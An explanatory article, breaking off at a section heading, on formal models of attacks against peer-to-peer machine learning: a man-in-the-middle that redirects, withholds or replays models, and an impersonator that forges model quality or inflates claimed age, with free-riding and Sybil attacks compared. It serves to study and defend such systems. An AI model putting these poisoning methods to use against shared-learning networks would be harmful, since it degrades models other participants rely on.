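# Man-in-the-middle and impersonator adversaries when machine-learning models are shared between peers

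## How peers share and merge models

In peer-to-peer machine learning, many participants, called peers, train models on their own private data and improve them by exchanging models with each other. A model is a set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until they turn an input, such as an email, into a useful output, such as whether the email is spam. Each peer sends its model to others and merges the models it receives with its own. No central server checks what peers send, which leaves room for interference. Formal research on one family of these systems considers two attackers, the man-in-the-middle and the impersonator. Both act only while peers are exchanging models, and neither gathers data or trains a model. What they can achieve therefore depends on how peers send, receive and merge models.

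### Why peers send models and not data

Parties that want to train a good model together often cannot collect their data in one place. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, a survey of collaborative learning (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026), lists privacy legislation, disputes over data ownership and the difficulty of coordinating many parties as obstacles. Hospitals and financial firms hold large datasets that they cannot share, while phones and vehicles each hold too little data to train an accurate model alone. Sending models instead of data gets around both problems and takes far less communication.

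Sharing models instead of data improves privacy, but only to a limited extent. Ozturk, Atli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* that keeping medical images where they are gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because someone who sees the transmitted parameters may still infer things about the images.

In federated learning, the best-known arrangement, a server sends out a model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server combines their results. Gossip learning has no server. Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011) proposed it in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data* for an extreme case in which every peer holds a single record, such as one user's profile, that must not leave the device. One record is not enough to train on, so each model moves from one random peer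 to the next, and every peer adjusts it slightly using the local record.

The version that the formal work cites comes from Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity (2019), in *Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning*. Here a peer may hold many records, and every peer runs the same short routine:

1. It starts with a blank model, all of whose parameters are zero.
2. At regular intervals it picks another peer and sends that peer its current model.
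3. When a model arrives, it merges the newcomer with its own, usually by averaging the parameters.
4. It trains the merged model on its local data and keeps the result as its current model.

The peers do not synchronise these cycles, which repeat indefinitely. Each sender passes on its model's parameters and its "age", the amount of training it has had, and the receiver gives an older model more weight in the average. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 peers, Hegedűs and colleagues found that gossip learning beat federated learning whenever the training data were spread evenly, and did about as well overall. Gossip learning also has no single point of failure.

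Those tests used simple linear models. Ozturk and colleagues have since tried gossip learning with deep networks, on 277,524 small images of breast tissue divided among six peers. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the model ranks every cancerous image above every healthy one and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. In their main experiment, gossip with every peer connected to every other scored 0.8751, and the server-based method scored 0.8801.

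Papers use the term "gossip learning" loosely. In that experiment, every peer exchanged models with all its neighbours in each round. *HEAL* (2026), a paper on decentralised learning, would class this as epidemic learning, because it uses "gossip" only for sending to one random neighbour at a time. The formal work also uses the term "gossip learning", although its peers do not choose partners at random and the network layout fixes in advance who may send to whom.

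### Social Explainable AI

Research on the two attackers entered this field through Social Explainable AI, a European research project led by Italy's national research council from March 2021 to October 2024. Its central idea is the "Personal AI Valet", a program that represents one person in a network of such programs. According to Central European University's project description, a valet stores its owner's digital traces, extracts meaning from them and connects with other people's valets. The valets' models should also be explainable, meaning that people can understand them. The planned uses included traffic management and fake news detection. UKRI's *SAI*, the British funder's page on the project, also lists pandemic tracking.

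Valets learn from one another, so a bad valet can do harm. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, observed that researchers had concentrated on making the system work and had largely ignored malicious or faulty behaviour. They built a first formal model of the exchange that included both the man-in-the-middle and the impersonator, and called their results preliminary. Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski (2024), in *Scalable Verification of Social Explainable AI by Variable Abstraction*, extended the model to more network layouts and ways of merging.

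### Three phases and one number

A formal model here is a mathematical description of the whole system, giving the states each peer can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. A program called a model checker can search the possible sequences of steps. The search is feasible only if the description is small, so the formal models contain no parameters, images or emails, and they reduce each trained model to a single number, its quality. Kurpiewski and colleagues acknowledge this loss of detail and accept it because they want to cover a broad range of interactions rather than verify a particular learning algorithm.

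Every honest peer goes through three phases.

The peer collects data in units and counts them with a counter that, in the 2023 code, stops at two. Its data is "incomplete" if it stops with no units, complete with one, and too much with two.

**Learning.** The peer chooses how many steps to train for, up to a limit, and its model ends up under-trained, properly trained or over-trained. An over-trained model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Proper training raises the model's quality by one, up to a maximum of 2, while under-training and over-training each lower it by one, down to a minimum of 0. A peer that starts at 0 therefore needs two rounds of proper training to reach 2 on its own. In *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim (2023) reused this formal model to test a software tool and set a quality of at least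 2 as the peers' common goal.

In the sharing phase, the peers send their models to one another. A peer can then return to the learning phase or stop. A peer can also reach the sharing phase without having gathered data or learned anything.

The arithmetic of the learning phase is crude. In the code that Kurpiewski and colleagues print, a single training step on complete data counts as over-training, and a model can become properly trained only through one step on incomplete data. This looks like a mistake, but it matters little if one reads quality as a counter that can go up or down rather than as a simulation of training. In the 2024 version, a peer that learns without data keeps its quality unchanged, whereas the 2023 code would subtract a point.

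### Accepting and merging a model

In the 2023 description, the receiver checks the quality of the incoming model and accepts or rejects it, but the paper gives no threshold. If the receiver accepts, it merges the two models, and the result has the higher of the two qualities. The printed code does not quite match this description because it has no branch for rejection and a comment describes the outcome as the average.

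How much this discrepancy matters depends on which merging rule is correct. If merging always yields the higher of the two qualities, rejecting models makes almost no difference, because a peer that refuses every worse model ends up with the same quality as if it had accepted them all. If merging averages the two qualities, rejecting a worse model prevents a loss. For example, a peer of quality 2 that accepts a model of quality 0 drops to 1.

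The 2024 paper drops the decision to accept or reject and makes the merge rule a setting that the researcher chooses. Write *q* for the quality of the receiver's own model and *r* for that of the model it receives. The new quality is then one of the following:

| Merge rule | New quality | Quality 2 receives 0 | Quality 0 receives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(*q*, *r*) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | (*q* + *r*) / 2 | 1 | 1 |
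| Maximum | max(*q*, *r*) | 2 | 2 |

The exchange changes only the receiver's number. Under the minimum rule, a peer can never gain by receiving a model, and under the maximum rule, it can never lose. Only the average allows both gains and losses, and in that respect it is the closest of the three to practice. In *P4L*, Arapakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), who built a peer-to-peer learning system for phones, expect that an exchange may improve or weaken a peer's model.

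Their system also has a practical version of acceptance and rejection. After each exchange, a peer tests the updated model on its own data and discards the update if accuracy has fallen. Peers in the formal models have no such test and know an incoming model's quality only from the number the sender reports. This is harmless as long as every sender is honest.

### Who sends to whom, and in what order

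The pattern of permitted transfers is the topology of the network. The 2023 paper has only a ring; Jamroga and colleagues use three layouts.

- In a **ring**, each peer receives from the peer before it and sends to the peer after it, and the last sends to the first.
- In a **tree**, models travel downwards from a single peer at the root. Every other peer has one parent, from which it receives, and at most two children, to which it sends.
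- In a **reversed cascade**, the peers have numbers, and each one receives from all peers with lower numbers before it sends to those with higher numbers.

If every permitted transfer takes place once, four peers make four transfers in a ring, three in a tree and six in a reversed cascade. The peers' roles also differ between layouts. In a ring, all peers have the same role apart from the order in which they send. The root of a tree never receives a model, so no other peer's model can help or harm it, and the peers at the bottom only receive. In a reversed cascade, peer 1 only sends and the last peer only receives.

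In the formal model, a transfer happens only when the sender is ready to send and the receiver is ready to receive. If every peer in the ring tried to receive first, they would all wait forever, which is called deadlock. Kurpiewski and colleagues avoid this by having even-numbered peers send before they receive and odd-numbered peers receive before they send.

In an example with four peers under the maximum rule, peer 2 starts the sharing phase with a model of quality 2, and the other three have models of quality 0. Peers 2 and 4 send first. Peer 3 receives peer 2's model and rises to 2, while peer 1 receives peer 4's model and stays at 0. The odd-numbered peers then send. Peer 1's model does not improve peer 2's, but peer 3 sends its newly merged model to peer 4, which rises to 2. After one sharing phase, three of the four peers have reached the goal, and peer 1 must wait for the next round.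 Even-numbered peers send the models they produced in the learning phase, whereas odd-numbered peers send models they have already merged with another peer's.

The 2024 paper reverses the order, so odd-numbered peers send first. (Its text then assigns the opposite order to "odd" peers too, which must be a mistake for "even".) Either order prevents the deadlock.

### What an attacker model is

So far every peer has followed the protocol. To study what happens when someone does not, researchers add an attacker model, which lists the actions the attacker can take but gives it no motive or plan. An attacker that can redirect messages may do so to ruin a rival's model or because of a software fault, or it may leave the messages alone. The formal model permits all of these cases, and the model checker searches through them. Researchers can add a plan separately. Jamroga and Kim, for instance, gave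 their attacker the power to stand in for any peer and fake its quality, then fixed its behaviour so that it always shared a model of the lowest quality.

A result about an attacker model therefore holds only for the actions that model lists. Jamroga and colleagues acknowledge that their own two attacker models are not a complete analysis of the threats. The man-in-the-middle can intercept a machine-learning model on its way from one peer to another and redirect it, but cannot change it. The impersonator acts in place of one peer and can forge a machine-learning model of any quality before each transfer.

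## The man-in-the-middle: intercepting and redirecting models unchanged

In the 2023 formal model by Kurpiewski and colleagues, the man-in-the-middle is an extra participant called "the intruder". During the sharing phase, it can intercept any model an honest peer sends and pass it to any other peer. Jamroga and colleagues also let the attacker redirect what it intercepts, but they add that it does so "without any changes on the message content", a restriction the 2023 text doesn't state. In other areas of computer security, a man-in-the-middle can usually rewrite messages too, so the name suggests a stronger attacker than the one in these papers.

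The man-in-the-middle leaves every peer honest and acts only on the links between them. Both papers describe it poorly when they introduce their two attacks together as cases in which a malicious party takes over one or more nodes of the network. This attacker can act on every link, as the network's operator could, whereas someone who had broken into a single router could redirect only the models that passed through it.

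### One state and one stored number

The code that Kurpiewski and colleagues published describes the attacker for a network of two peers. It has a single state and a single variable, which holds the quality of the last model the attacker intercepted. There are four steps:

| Step | Stored quality afterwards |
|---|---|
| Peer 1 sends its model to the attacker | Peer 1's quality |
| Attacker passes the stored model to peer 1 | Same as before |
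| Peer 2 sends its model to the attacker | Peer 2's quality |
| Attacker passes the stored model to peer 2 | Same as before |

Every step begins and ends in the same state, so the code imposes no order on them. A larger network needs one intercepting step and one delivering step per peer, or ten steps for five peers. Each step is shared, meaning the attacker and the peer must take it together. The attacker therefore cannot intercept a model before its sender is ready to send it, or deliver one to a peer that is not ready to receive it.

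The printed code for an honest peer lets peer 1 receive from peer 3 and send to peer 2, but omits the matching steps for exchanging models with the attacker. The experiments presumably used a fuller version, in which a peer may send its model to the attacker instead of its neighbour, and may likewise receive one from the attacker. If so, an intercepted model reaches its intended receiver only when the attacker delivers it.

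The four-peer ring from the earlier example, in which only peer 2 starts with a model of quality 2, shows how much the attacker can do with one variable. Without interference, peer 2's model goes to peer 3, and peer 4's, of quality 0, goes to peer 1. The attacker can swap them:

1. It intercepts peer 2's model and stores a quality of 2.
2. It delivers that model to peer 1, which was waiting for one from peer 4.
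3. It intercepts peer 4's model, and the stored quality drops to 0.
4. It delivers that model to peer 3, which was waiting for one from peer 2.

The attacker never held more than one model at a time. Each peer also sent or received exactly once, as in a normal run of the protocol, so the order of events gives no sign of interference.

Each interception overwrites the model already in the single variable, so the attacker cannot collect models and choose among them later. It can keep one model indefinitely, but only by letting all other traffic pass.

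Jamroga and colleagues use the same attacker specification for all nine combinations of topology and merge rule. They can do so because the attacker merges nothing and has no place of its own in the topology. The topology still affects which peers can receive a model from the attacker. The root of a tree, for example, has no receiving step in the ordinary protocol, so the attacker cannot deliver anything to it unless the researchers add one. "Any other peer" in the definition therefore means any peer that is waiting for a model.

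### What the attacker can and cannot do

Neither paper lists the attacker's powers one by one, but four follow from the definition and the code:

- It can withhold a model, because no step forces it to deliver what it has intercepted. The sender has already moved on, so the intended receiver in a ring stays at its receiving step until the attacker hands it something.
- It can deliver a model to the wrong peer. The code even lets it return a model to the peer that sent it, although the text of the 2023 paper mentions only other peers.
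- It can deliver the same model several times, because delivery does not clear the variable.
- It can deliver a model late, after any number of other steps.

The attacker cannot alter or invent a model, because the code assigns only the peers' own qualities to the variable. It cannot train a model, and it cannot merge two intercepted models, because each new interception replaces the old value.

Under these exclusions, the attacker can deliver only models that peers have sent. Each model keeps the quality it had when the peer sent it, so its claimed quality always matches its true quality. If no peer ever sends a model worse than quality 1, the attacker cannot deliver one either. It can still keep good models from the peers that need them.

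### Stale copies, wrong names and an empty variable

A man-in-the-middle can deliver an outdated model without changing it. Suppose that peer 1 sends a model of quality 0 and the attacker keeps it. Peer 1 then trains properly twice, raising its own model to quality 2, before the attacker delivers the old one to peer 2. The code allows this because it copies the quality at the moment of interception and does not track later changes to the sender's model. The stale copy still counts as unchanged under the definition because its content is exactly what peer 1 sent. In network security, this is called a replay. A signature would not expose it, because the model is genuine, so the receiver would need some way to check that the model is current.

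Over-training lowers a model's quality, so a copy from before a bad round of training may be better than the sender's current model. Some systems would also give an old copy less weight. In the gossip protocol of Hegedűs and colleagues, which weights models by their "age", a stale copy would arrive with its original, lower age and so count for less in the average. That would limit the damage, but the receiver would not learn from it that a newer version exists.

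A genuine model that arrives under another sender's name is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the message includes the name. In the formal models, a transfer includes a quality but no sender's name. Peer 3 in a ring has only one regular source, peer 2, so it treats whatever arrives as peer 2's model. The attacker can therefore misattribute a model by redirecting it unchanged. If each message did include its sender's name, the attacker would have to either leave the name alone, which would reveal the redirection, or rewrite it, which the definition forbids.

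The sender's name doesn't matter to peers that judge a model only by its quality, as those in the 2023 paper do. It does matter in a later paper by Jamroga, Kurpiewski and colleagues, *Trust topologies in verification of social explainable AI*, which proposes that each peer accept or reject a model depending on whether it trusts the sender. A model from a distrusted peer could be accepted if it arrived in place of a trusted peer's model. The paper presents trust as a defence against both attackers, but it does not explain how a receiver would verify who sent a diverted model.

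The last case concerns the code more than the definition. The delivering steps carry no conditions, so the attacker can take one before it has intercepted anything. It would then deliver the variable's initial value, which the listing doesn't declare. Kurpiewski and colleagues could have prevented this in STV, the model checker they used. Its input language, presented in *Strategic Verifier (STV)* (Kurpiewski, 2024), supports initial values and conditions on steps, and the honest peer's code from 2023 already uses such conditions.

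If the variable starts at 0, the usual default for a counter, a peer could receive a model of quality 0 that nobody made. This is strictly forgery, but a very restricted kind, because the attacker cannot choose the value and can do it only before its first interception. The invented model could still lower the receiver's quality under the minimum or average rule. An honest peer that starts at 0 and skips training may also send a model of quality 0, and in such runs the attacker can get one by interception, without forgery. The text of the 2023 paper describes an attacker that intercepts a model "and then" passes it on, so the early delivery is most likely an oversight. A condition that blocks delivery until the first interception would remove it.

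### Why the attacker can only weaken a guarantee

The man-in-the-middle does not have to do anything. From this, Jamroga and colleagues conclude that every run of the system that is possible without the attacker is also possible with it, where a run is one complete sequence of steps. The argument, with its consequence for guarantees, goes as follows:

1. Adding the attacker takes no steps away from the honest peers, which can still send models to each other directly.
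2. Nothing obliges the attacker to intercept.
3. Any run that is possible without the attacker is therefore possible with it: the attacker stays idle and the peers carry on as before.
4. A guarantee is a claim about all runs, so a single run that breaks it is enough to refute it.
5. If some run breaks a guarantee when there is no attacker, the same run is available when there is one, and the guarantee fails there too.

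Let *R*₀ be the set of runs without the attacker and *R*₁ the set of runs with it. Steps 1 to 3 show that *R*₀ ⊆ *R*₁, so any property that holds for every run in *R*₁ also holds for every run in *R*₀.

The converse fails, because *R*₁ also contains runs in which the attacker acts. For example, the guarantee that each peer in a ring receives only models that the peer before it sent holds in every run without the attacker, but fails if the attacker redirects one model.

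This saves work for a model checker, since any guarantee that it finds to fail without the attacker must also fail with the attacker. It also means that when a guarantee fails with the man-in-the-middle present, the attacker may not be the cause. For instance, peers in these formal models may skip learning altogether, so a guarantee that their machine-learning models will always improve fails even without an attacker. A failure shows what the attacker can do only if the guarantee holds when the attacker is absent.

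The argument fits the 2024 paper well because Jamroga and colleagues write their requirements in ACTL, a logic for claims about every possible run. Jamroga and Kim use the same principle for a different purpose. Their tool replaces a large formal model with a simpler one that allows at least as much behaviour, so any ACTL claim that holds in the simpler model also holds in the original.

For claims that some run reaches a good result, the implication goes the opposite way, so a claim that is true without the attacker stays true when the attacker is present. Kurpiewski and colleagues ask whether the attacker has a plan that works whatever the other peers do, and knowing that one set of runs contains the other is not enough to answer this.

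The premises also depend on the formal model. Some analyses of security protocols let the attacker carry every message, so no message would arrive if the attacker were idle. The second premise would then have to be that the attacker may forward everything promptly and correctly. The measure of success must also stay the same. Jamroga and colleagues meet this condition by averaging quality over the same honest peers in both cases and leaving out the attacker's stored number.

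Deadlock is an exception. Jamroga and colleagues define it as a state of the whole system from which no further step is possible, so a system that can deadlock on its own may be free of deadlock once an attacker is added. Suppose a badly designed protocol leaves every peer waiting to receive a model after one round of exchanges. Without an attacker, the system has stopped for good. An attacker that still holds a model from that round could deliver it and get the peers moving again. The peers could still wait forever if the attacker stayed idle, but that would not count as deadlock, because a next step exists.

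### Eavesdroppers, relays and wormholes

An eavesdropper reads models in transit but lets each one arrive where and when its sender intended. Eavesdropping would not change the formal models' results, because it does not affect any peer's quality. It harms privacy, which these formal models do not cover.

The man-in-the-middle learns the quality of each model it intercepts, since the code copies that number. In the analysis by Kurpiewski and colleagues, the attacker can base its plan only on its own current state, which here is essentially the stored number. It has no record of earlier interceptions and cannot see the models that the peers hold. An attacker that redirected encrypted models without being able to open them would still be a man-in-the-middle in this sense, because the definition does not require it to read them.

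A closer analogy from network security is the relay attack, which forwards genuine messages between two devices that are too far apart to communicate directly. Car thieves use it against keyless entry by placing one device near the owner's key and another near the car. The devices pass the signals back and forth, and the car unlocks as if the key were beside it.

The wormhole attack targets a whole wireless network in a similar way. In Hu, Perrig and Johnson's *Packet Leashes*, the attacker records packets, the small units in which networks send data, at one location, tunnels all or some of them to another and retransmits them there. The attacker doesn't need to control any of the network's computers, and the attack works even if all communication is authentic and confidential. Maheshwari, Gao and Das (2007) point out that the attacker can replay encrypted packets without decoding them. The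 attacker can even forward a packet bit by bit, before all of it has arrived.

*TrueLink*, by Eriksson, Krishnamurthy and Faloutsos, describes the result as a "virtual link under attacker control". A man-in-the-middle among peers also creates such a link when it delivers peer 2's model to peer 1, because the ring has no link from peer 2 to peer 1.

A wormhole, however, does its damage by making distant devices register each other as neighbours. Other devices then send their traffic through the tunnel, and the attacker can drop any of it. In the formal models, the topology is fixed in advance, so peers do not discover their neighbours or search for routes. A false link harms them only through the machine-learning model that arrives over it, or the one that fails to arrive because the attacker sent it elsewhere.

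The attacks also differ in timing. A relay has to be fast because the car accepts its key's reply only for a short time, and a wormhole attracts traffic by appearing to offer a shorter route. The man-in-the-middle among peers has no such deadline, so it can hold a model through several rounds of training and deliver it long after the sender's own model has changed.

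## The impersonator: taking a peer's place and forging its models

Unlike the man-in-the-middle, the impersonator replaces a selected peer, so a five-peer network under this attack has only four honest peers. As Jamroga and colleagues define it, the impersonator takes part only in the sharing phase, and sends and receives as the replaced peer's role prescribes. It differs from an honest peer only in that it can forge a model "of any chosen quality" before each transfer.

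### A peer with two phases missing

Kurpiewski and colleagues wrote the attacker's code for an impersonator in the place of peer 2 in a ring. It runs in a loop:

1. The impersonator sets its quality to 0, 1 or 2.
2. It sends its model to peer 3.
3. It receives peer 1's model.
4. It goes back to the start and chooses a quality again.

The impersonator follows the same order as an honest even-numbered peer and chooses from the same range of qualities. Its code omits everything before the sharing phase. After choosing a quality, the impersonator can only send, because the code has no step for staying silent.

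The impersonator discards the model it receives from peer 1, whereas an honest peer 2 would merge it and pass on some of the benefit in the next round. In the 2024 version, however, the impersonator's specification matches an honest peer's sharing phase, so the impersonator may merge what it receives, but its next forgery can overwrite the result.

How much an impersonator can do depends on which peer it replaces. A peer at the bottom of a tree or at the end of a reversed cascade never sends models, so an impersonator there gains nothing from being able to forge them. At the root of a tree, an impersonator sends to two children and chooses afresh before each transfer, so it can give one child a model of quality 2 and the other a model of quality 0. A Byzantine node, which may break the protocol in any way, can do this too. In a ring, an impersonator sends only once per sharing phase, so it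 can vary its forgeries only from one round to the next.

The impersonator has no control over links between other peers. If it takes peer 2's place, it cannot stop or divert the model that peer 3 sends to peer 4, although that model may already contain its forgery.

### Lying about quality and forging a good model

The papers disagree about what the impersonator fakes. Kurpiewski and colleagues write that it can "fake the quality of its local AI model" and so trick the next peer into accepting it. In their later paper on trust, Jamroga and colleagues likewise describe an attacker that misrepresents how good its model is. In both descriptions, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and reports a false number for its quality. In the 2024 definition, the attacker instead produces a model that really has the quality it chose.

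A model's claimed quality is the quality its sender reports, which may differ from its true quality. Suppose an impersonator has taken peer A's place and sends one model to an honest peer B. B accepts the model and merges it with its own, which averages the two models' qualities. B cannot measure true quality, so it calculates the merged model's quality from the number the impersonator reported.

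| B's quality before | Claimed quality of A's model | True quality of A's model | B's true quality after | Quality B calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the attacker helps B. In the second, B gains nothing but believes it has improved, and in the third, it loses a point without noticing. B will then report the wrong number to the next peer, so an honest peer can spread a false claim.

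A false quality label also undermines the maximum rule, under which a peer should never lose quality by merging. A peer can only apply that rule by keeping the model with the higher label. If its own model has quality 1 and it receives a worthless model labelled 2, it discards its own model and its quality falls to 0.

The formal models cannot represent any of this, because they store one number per peer. In the 2023 code, the impersonator's first step sets the same variable that holds an honest peer's quality, and the receiver merges from that variable, so whatever quality the attacker chooses becomes its true quality. The code fits the 2024 definition better than it fits the text it was published with. To represent a lie, the models would need separate variables for claimed and true quality, and an honest peer's decision to accept would have to depend on the claimed quality.

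The change of definition makes sense within the 2024 paper. Peers there no longer decide whether to accept a model, so the attacker has nobody to trick. But the change matters for anyone applying the results. If claims are always true, a peer can protect itself by refusing every model with a low number, but an attacker that can lie exploits that check by claiming a higher one.

### Claims that real senders make

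Real systems have no single number for quality, but some of them do rely on numbers that the sender supplies. In the gossip learning routine of Hegedűs and colleagues, this is the model's age, counted in training examples. If the receiver's model has age *t* and the incoming one has age *r*, the incoming parameters get the weight

*r* / (*t* + *r*)

and the receiver's own parameters get the rest. The receiver then takes the larger of the two ages as its own.

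The routine does not check the age. Suppose the receiver's model has seen 1,000 examples, and an impersonator sends random parameters with a claimed age of 99,000. The random parameters get a weight of 0.99, which nearly erases the receiver's model. The receiver also adopts the false age, so when it sends out the ruined model, other peers give it a high weight too. Because the size of each training step in this routine is inversely proportional to age, the receiver's own training also becomes about 99 times slower at repairing the damage.

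*Decentralized Edge Workload Forecasting With Gossip Learning*, a 2025 paper on predicting the load on small computing centres, has a merge rule that is even more exposed. The incoming model may completely replace the local one, with a probability that depends on their ages. If the incoming model is older, the probability is 1 − (*t*/*r*)², where *t* is the local model's age and *r* is the incoming model's claimed age, so a model that claims to be ten times as old as the local one replaces it 99% of the time. The paper also has a procedure in which each peer tests incoming models on its own data and merges only those with the lowest error, so a false age does not help a bad model pass.

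Many server-based systems have a similar weak point because they give more weight to participants that report more training data. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, uses a plain average instead, arguing that a server can hardly verify the reported counts.

### Is "any chosen quality" realistic?

Anyone can forge a low-quality model by filling it with zeros or random numbers, which takes no data and almost no computing. For high-quality models, the definition is generous to the impersonator, since it lets the impersonator skip the two rounds of training that an honest peer needs to get from quality 0 to 2 on its own.

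An attacker without its own data would have to get a good model elsewhere. It might train one outside the network or find one on the machine it has taken over. It can also keep a good model that another peer sends it, unless its role receives no models, as with the root of a tree. It can then make worse models by adding noise to a good one. A realistic impersonator can therefore forge models of any quality up to that of the best one it has obtained, and that limit changes over time.

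Giving the attacker too much power is safe when proving a guarantee, because a guarantee that holds against every forgery also holds against the feasible ones. But an attack found by a model checker may be impossible in practice if it needs a forged model of quality 2. An attack that needs only bad models is easy, and Jamroga and Kim limited their attacker to sharing models of the lowest quality. Lying about quality is easy at every level, since a high label takes no more effort than a low one. The formal models leave out such lies, although they are easier than forging good models when peers rely on claimed quality.

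### Free-riding: sending someone else's work

Copying has long been documented in federated learning, where a participant that benefits from the shared model without contributing to it is called a free-rider. Participants can have ordinary motives for free-riding. Nakamura studies networks of organisations, some of them competitors, whose budgets and priorities may change during a long collaboration. The server cannot observe training, so a free-rider only has to send something that looks like the result.

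The crudest method is to send random parameters. In a better one, the delta weight attack, the free-rider takes the change between the last two versions of the shared model the server sent out and adds it to the newer version. If a parameter went from 0.50 to 0.56, the free-rider returns 0.62. This looks like progress because it repeats the progress everyone else made in the previous round.

Such copies can be hard to spot. Nakamura tested an existing detector, WEF-defense, on participants that trained honestly for two rounds and then began to free-ride. On images of handwritten digits spread evenly among the participants, its F1 score against the delta weight attack was 0.198, where 1 means catching every free-rider with no false alarms. Nakamura's own detector averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. In that detector, the server uses the shared models it has already sent out to calculate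 what a copy would look like. Peers in a ring have no such common record. Peer 3 does not see what peer 1 sent to peer 2, so it cannot tell whether peer 2 is just passing it on.

Free-riding also occurs without a server. Huynh, Vinh and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, simulated peers on a grid, each of which exchanges models with four neighbours. Training costs a peer *c*, and merging brings it a benefit *B* whether or not it has trained. With the same neighbours, a peer that trains ends up with *B* − *c* and a free-rider with *B*, so free-riding always pays better. Peers in the simulation tended to imitate neighbours who did better than they did. Cooperation fell below 5%, and average accuracy was about 70%, compared with 82% when the researchers added rewards and penalties based on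 reputation. (Their free-rider is not quite consistent. In one passage it skips training, and in another it trains for its own benefit but sends back only the parameters it received.)

A free-rider and an impersonator can behave identically in the sharing phase. However, the free-rider acts under its own name and wants a good model for itself, so it has a reason to keep its forgeries harmless. The impersonator acts under another peer's name, has no set aim, and may send the worst model it can make.

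Copied models can do harm even when they look harmless. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that even a participant that keeps returning the shared model unchanged can make the result worse. The formal models do not account for this harm because they treat a copy of quality 2 the same as an independently trained model of quality 2. In practice, a peer that gets its own model back gains nothing from it, but might have gained something from a model trained on other data.

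### Who is behind the name

The word "impersonator" suggests an outsider who uses a member's name. If the network checks identity, the outsider needs that member's credential, such as a password or secret key. If it steals the key, its messages pass every check that the real peer's would. But if the real peer is still running, other peers may notice the theft because two machines are sending different models under one name.

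A compromised member is a real peer that an attacker has taken over. It has valid credentials, and nobody else is using its name. The attacker also gets the peer's data, its last trained model and whatever trust it has built up with others, all of which make convincing forgeries easier.

The papers mostly describe the impersonator as a compromised member. Kurpiewski and colleagues write of a peer "infected with malicious code", and the trust paper uses almost the same description. The 2024 phrase "in place of a selected AI agent" could also describe an outsider. Whether the impersonator is a member or an outsider makes no difference in the formal models, because they contain no passwords or keys, and the real peer disappears as soon as the impersonator takes over its role.

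The definition does not quite fit a compromised member, however, because Kurpiewski and colleagues rule out data gathering and learning for the impersonator, and an infected machine could presumably still do both. They give no reason for the restriction. It does keep the formal model small, and it does not weaken an attacker that can set model quality directly. With real models it would matter, because training is one of the main ways to make a good forgery.

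In a Sybil attack, one attacker runs many identities that look like separate peers. The attacker does not have to steal any of them if the network lets newcomers in freely. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes peer-to-peer training in which new machines can join without approval from a central authority. Open entry makes it easier to build a large network, but also easier to fill it with false members.

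Extra identities give an attacker more influence over a peer's model. In the grid that Huynh and colleagues used, each peer averages its own parameters with those of its four neighbours, so each model counts for one fifth. A single impersonator controls one fifth of a neighbour's averaged model. An attacker that holds all four neighbouring places controls four fifths, and the victim has no honest neighbour left to compare with. Extra identities also defeat rules that rely on counting participants. Nakamura, for instance, assumes that free-riders make up fewer than half of the participants, which one attacker could break by registering often enough. The attacker can also make each of its copies different by adding a little random noise.

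Neither formal paper covers Sybil attacks. Both fix the number of peers from the start and have the impersonator take only one place. Researchers could model an attacker that has taken over several existing peers by putting impersonators in several places at once and letting them follow a common plan. To model an attacker that invents new peers, they would also have to let the network grow.

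## How the two attackers compare with each other and with other standard ones

The impersonator can send a model that no honest peer made, and the man-in-the-middle can interfere between two honest peers. A system that withstands one may still fail against the other, so researchers have to test it against both.

### One outcome for each attacker

Peers in these formal models may train well, badly or not at all, so almost any final set of qualities can arise without an attacker. A fair comparison therefore starts after the learning phase, with the honest peers' qualities fixed.

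The minimum, the average and the maximum of two qualities all lie between those two qualities. Suppose every honest peer starts the sharing phase with a quality between *l* and *h*. The man-in-the-middle delivers only models that peers have sent, so every merge combines two qualities from that range and gives another one inside it. The attacker can bring about new values within the range. Under the average rule, a peer of quality 0 that receives a model of quality 2 ends up at 1, even if no peer had quality 1 before. But if all peers start at 2, the attacker cannot lower any of them, and if all start at 0, it cannot raise any. (The exceptions are an old copy kept from an earlier phase and the delivery from an empty variable.)

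An impersonator can leave the range with its first transfer. If all the honest peers in a ring have quality 2, an impersonator in peer 2's place can send peer 3 a model of quality 0. Peer 3's quality then drops to 1 under the average rule and to 0 under the minimum rule.

In the four-peer ring, again with the maximum rule, there is an outcome that only the man-in-the-middle can reach. Peer 2 starts with quality 2 and the others with 0. The table shows the qualities after one sharing phase, where *f* is whatever quality an impersonator forges.

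| Attacker | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Peer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Man-in-the-middle, swapping the first two models | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Impersonator in place of peer 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Impersonator in place of peer 2 | 0 | – | *f* | *f* |
| Impersonator in place of peer 3 | 0 | 2 | – | *f* |
| Impersonator in place of peer 4 | *f* | 2 | 2 | – |

The man-in-the-middle leaves peer 1 at 2 and peer 3 at 0, and no impersonator can achieve both. An impersonator that replaces peer 4 can raise peer 1, but it cannot stop peer 2's model from reaching peer 3. One that replaces peer 2 can keep peer 3 at 0, but peer 1 still receives the model from peer 4, which is honest, and that model is worth nothing. In a ring, an impersonator can falsify only one transfer per sharing phase, whereas the man-in-the-middle can interfere with all of them.

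### Where the difference narrows

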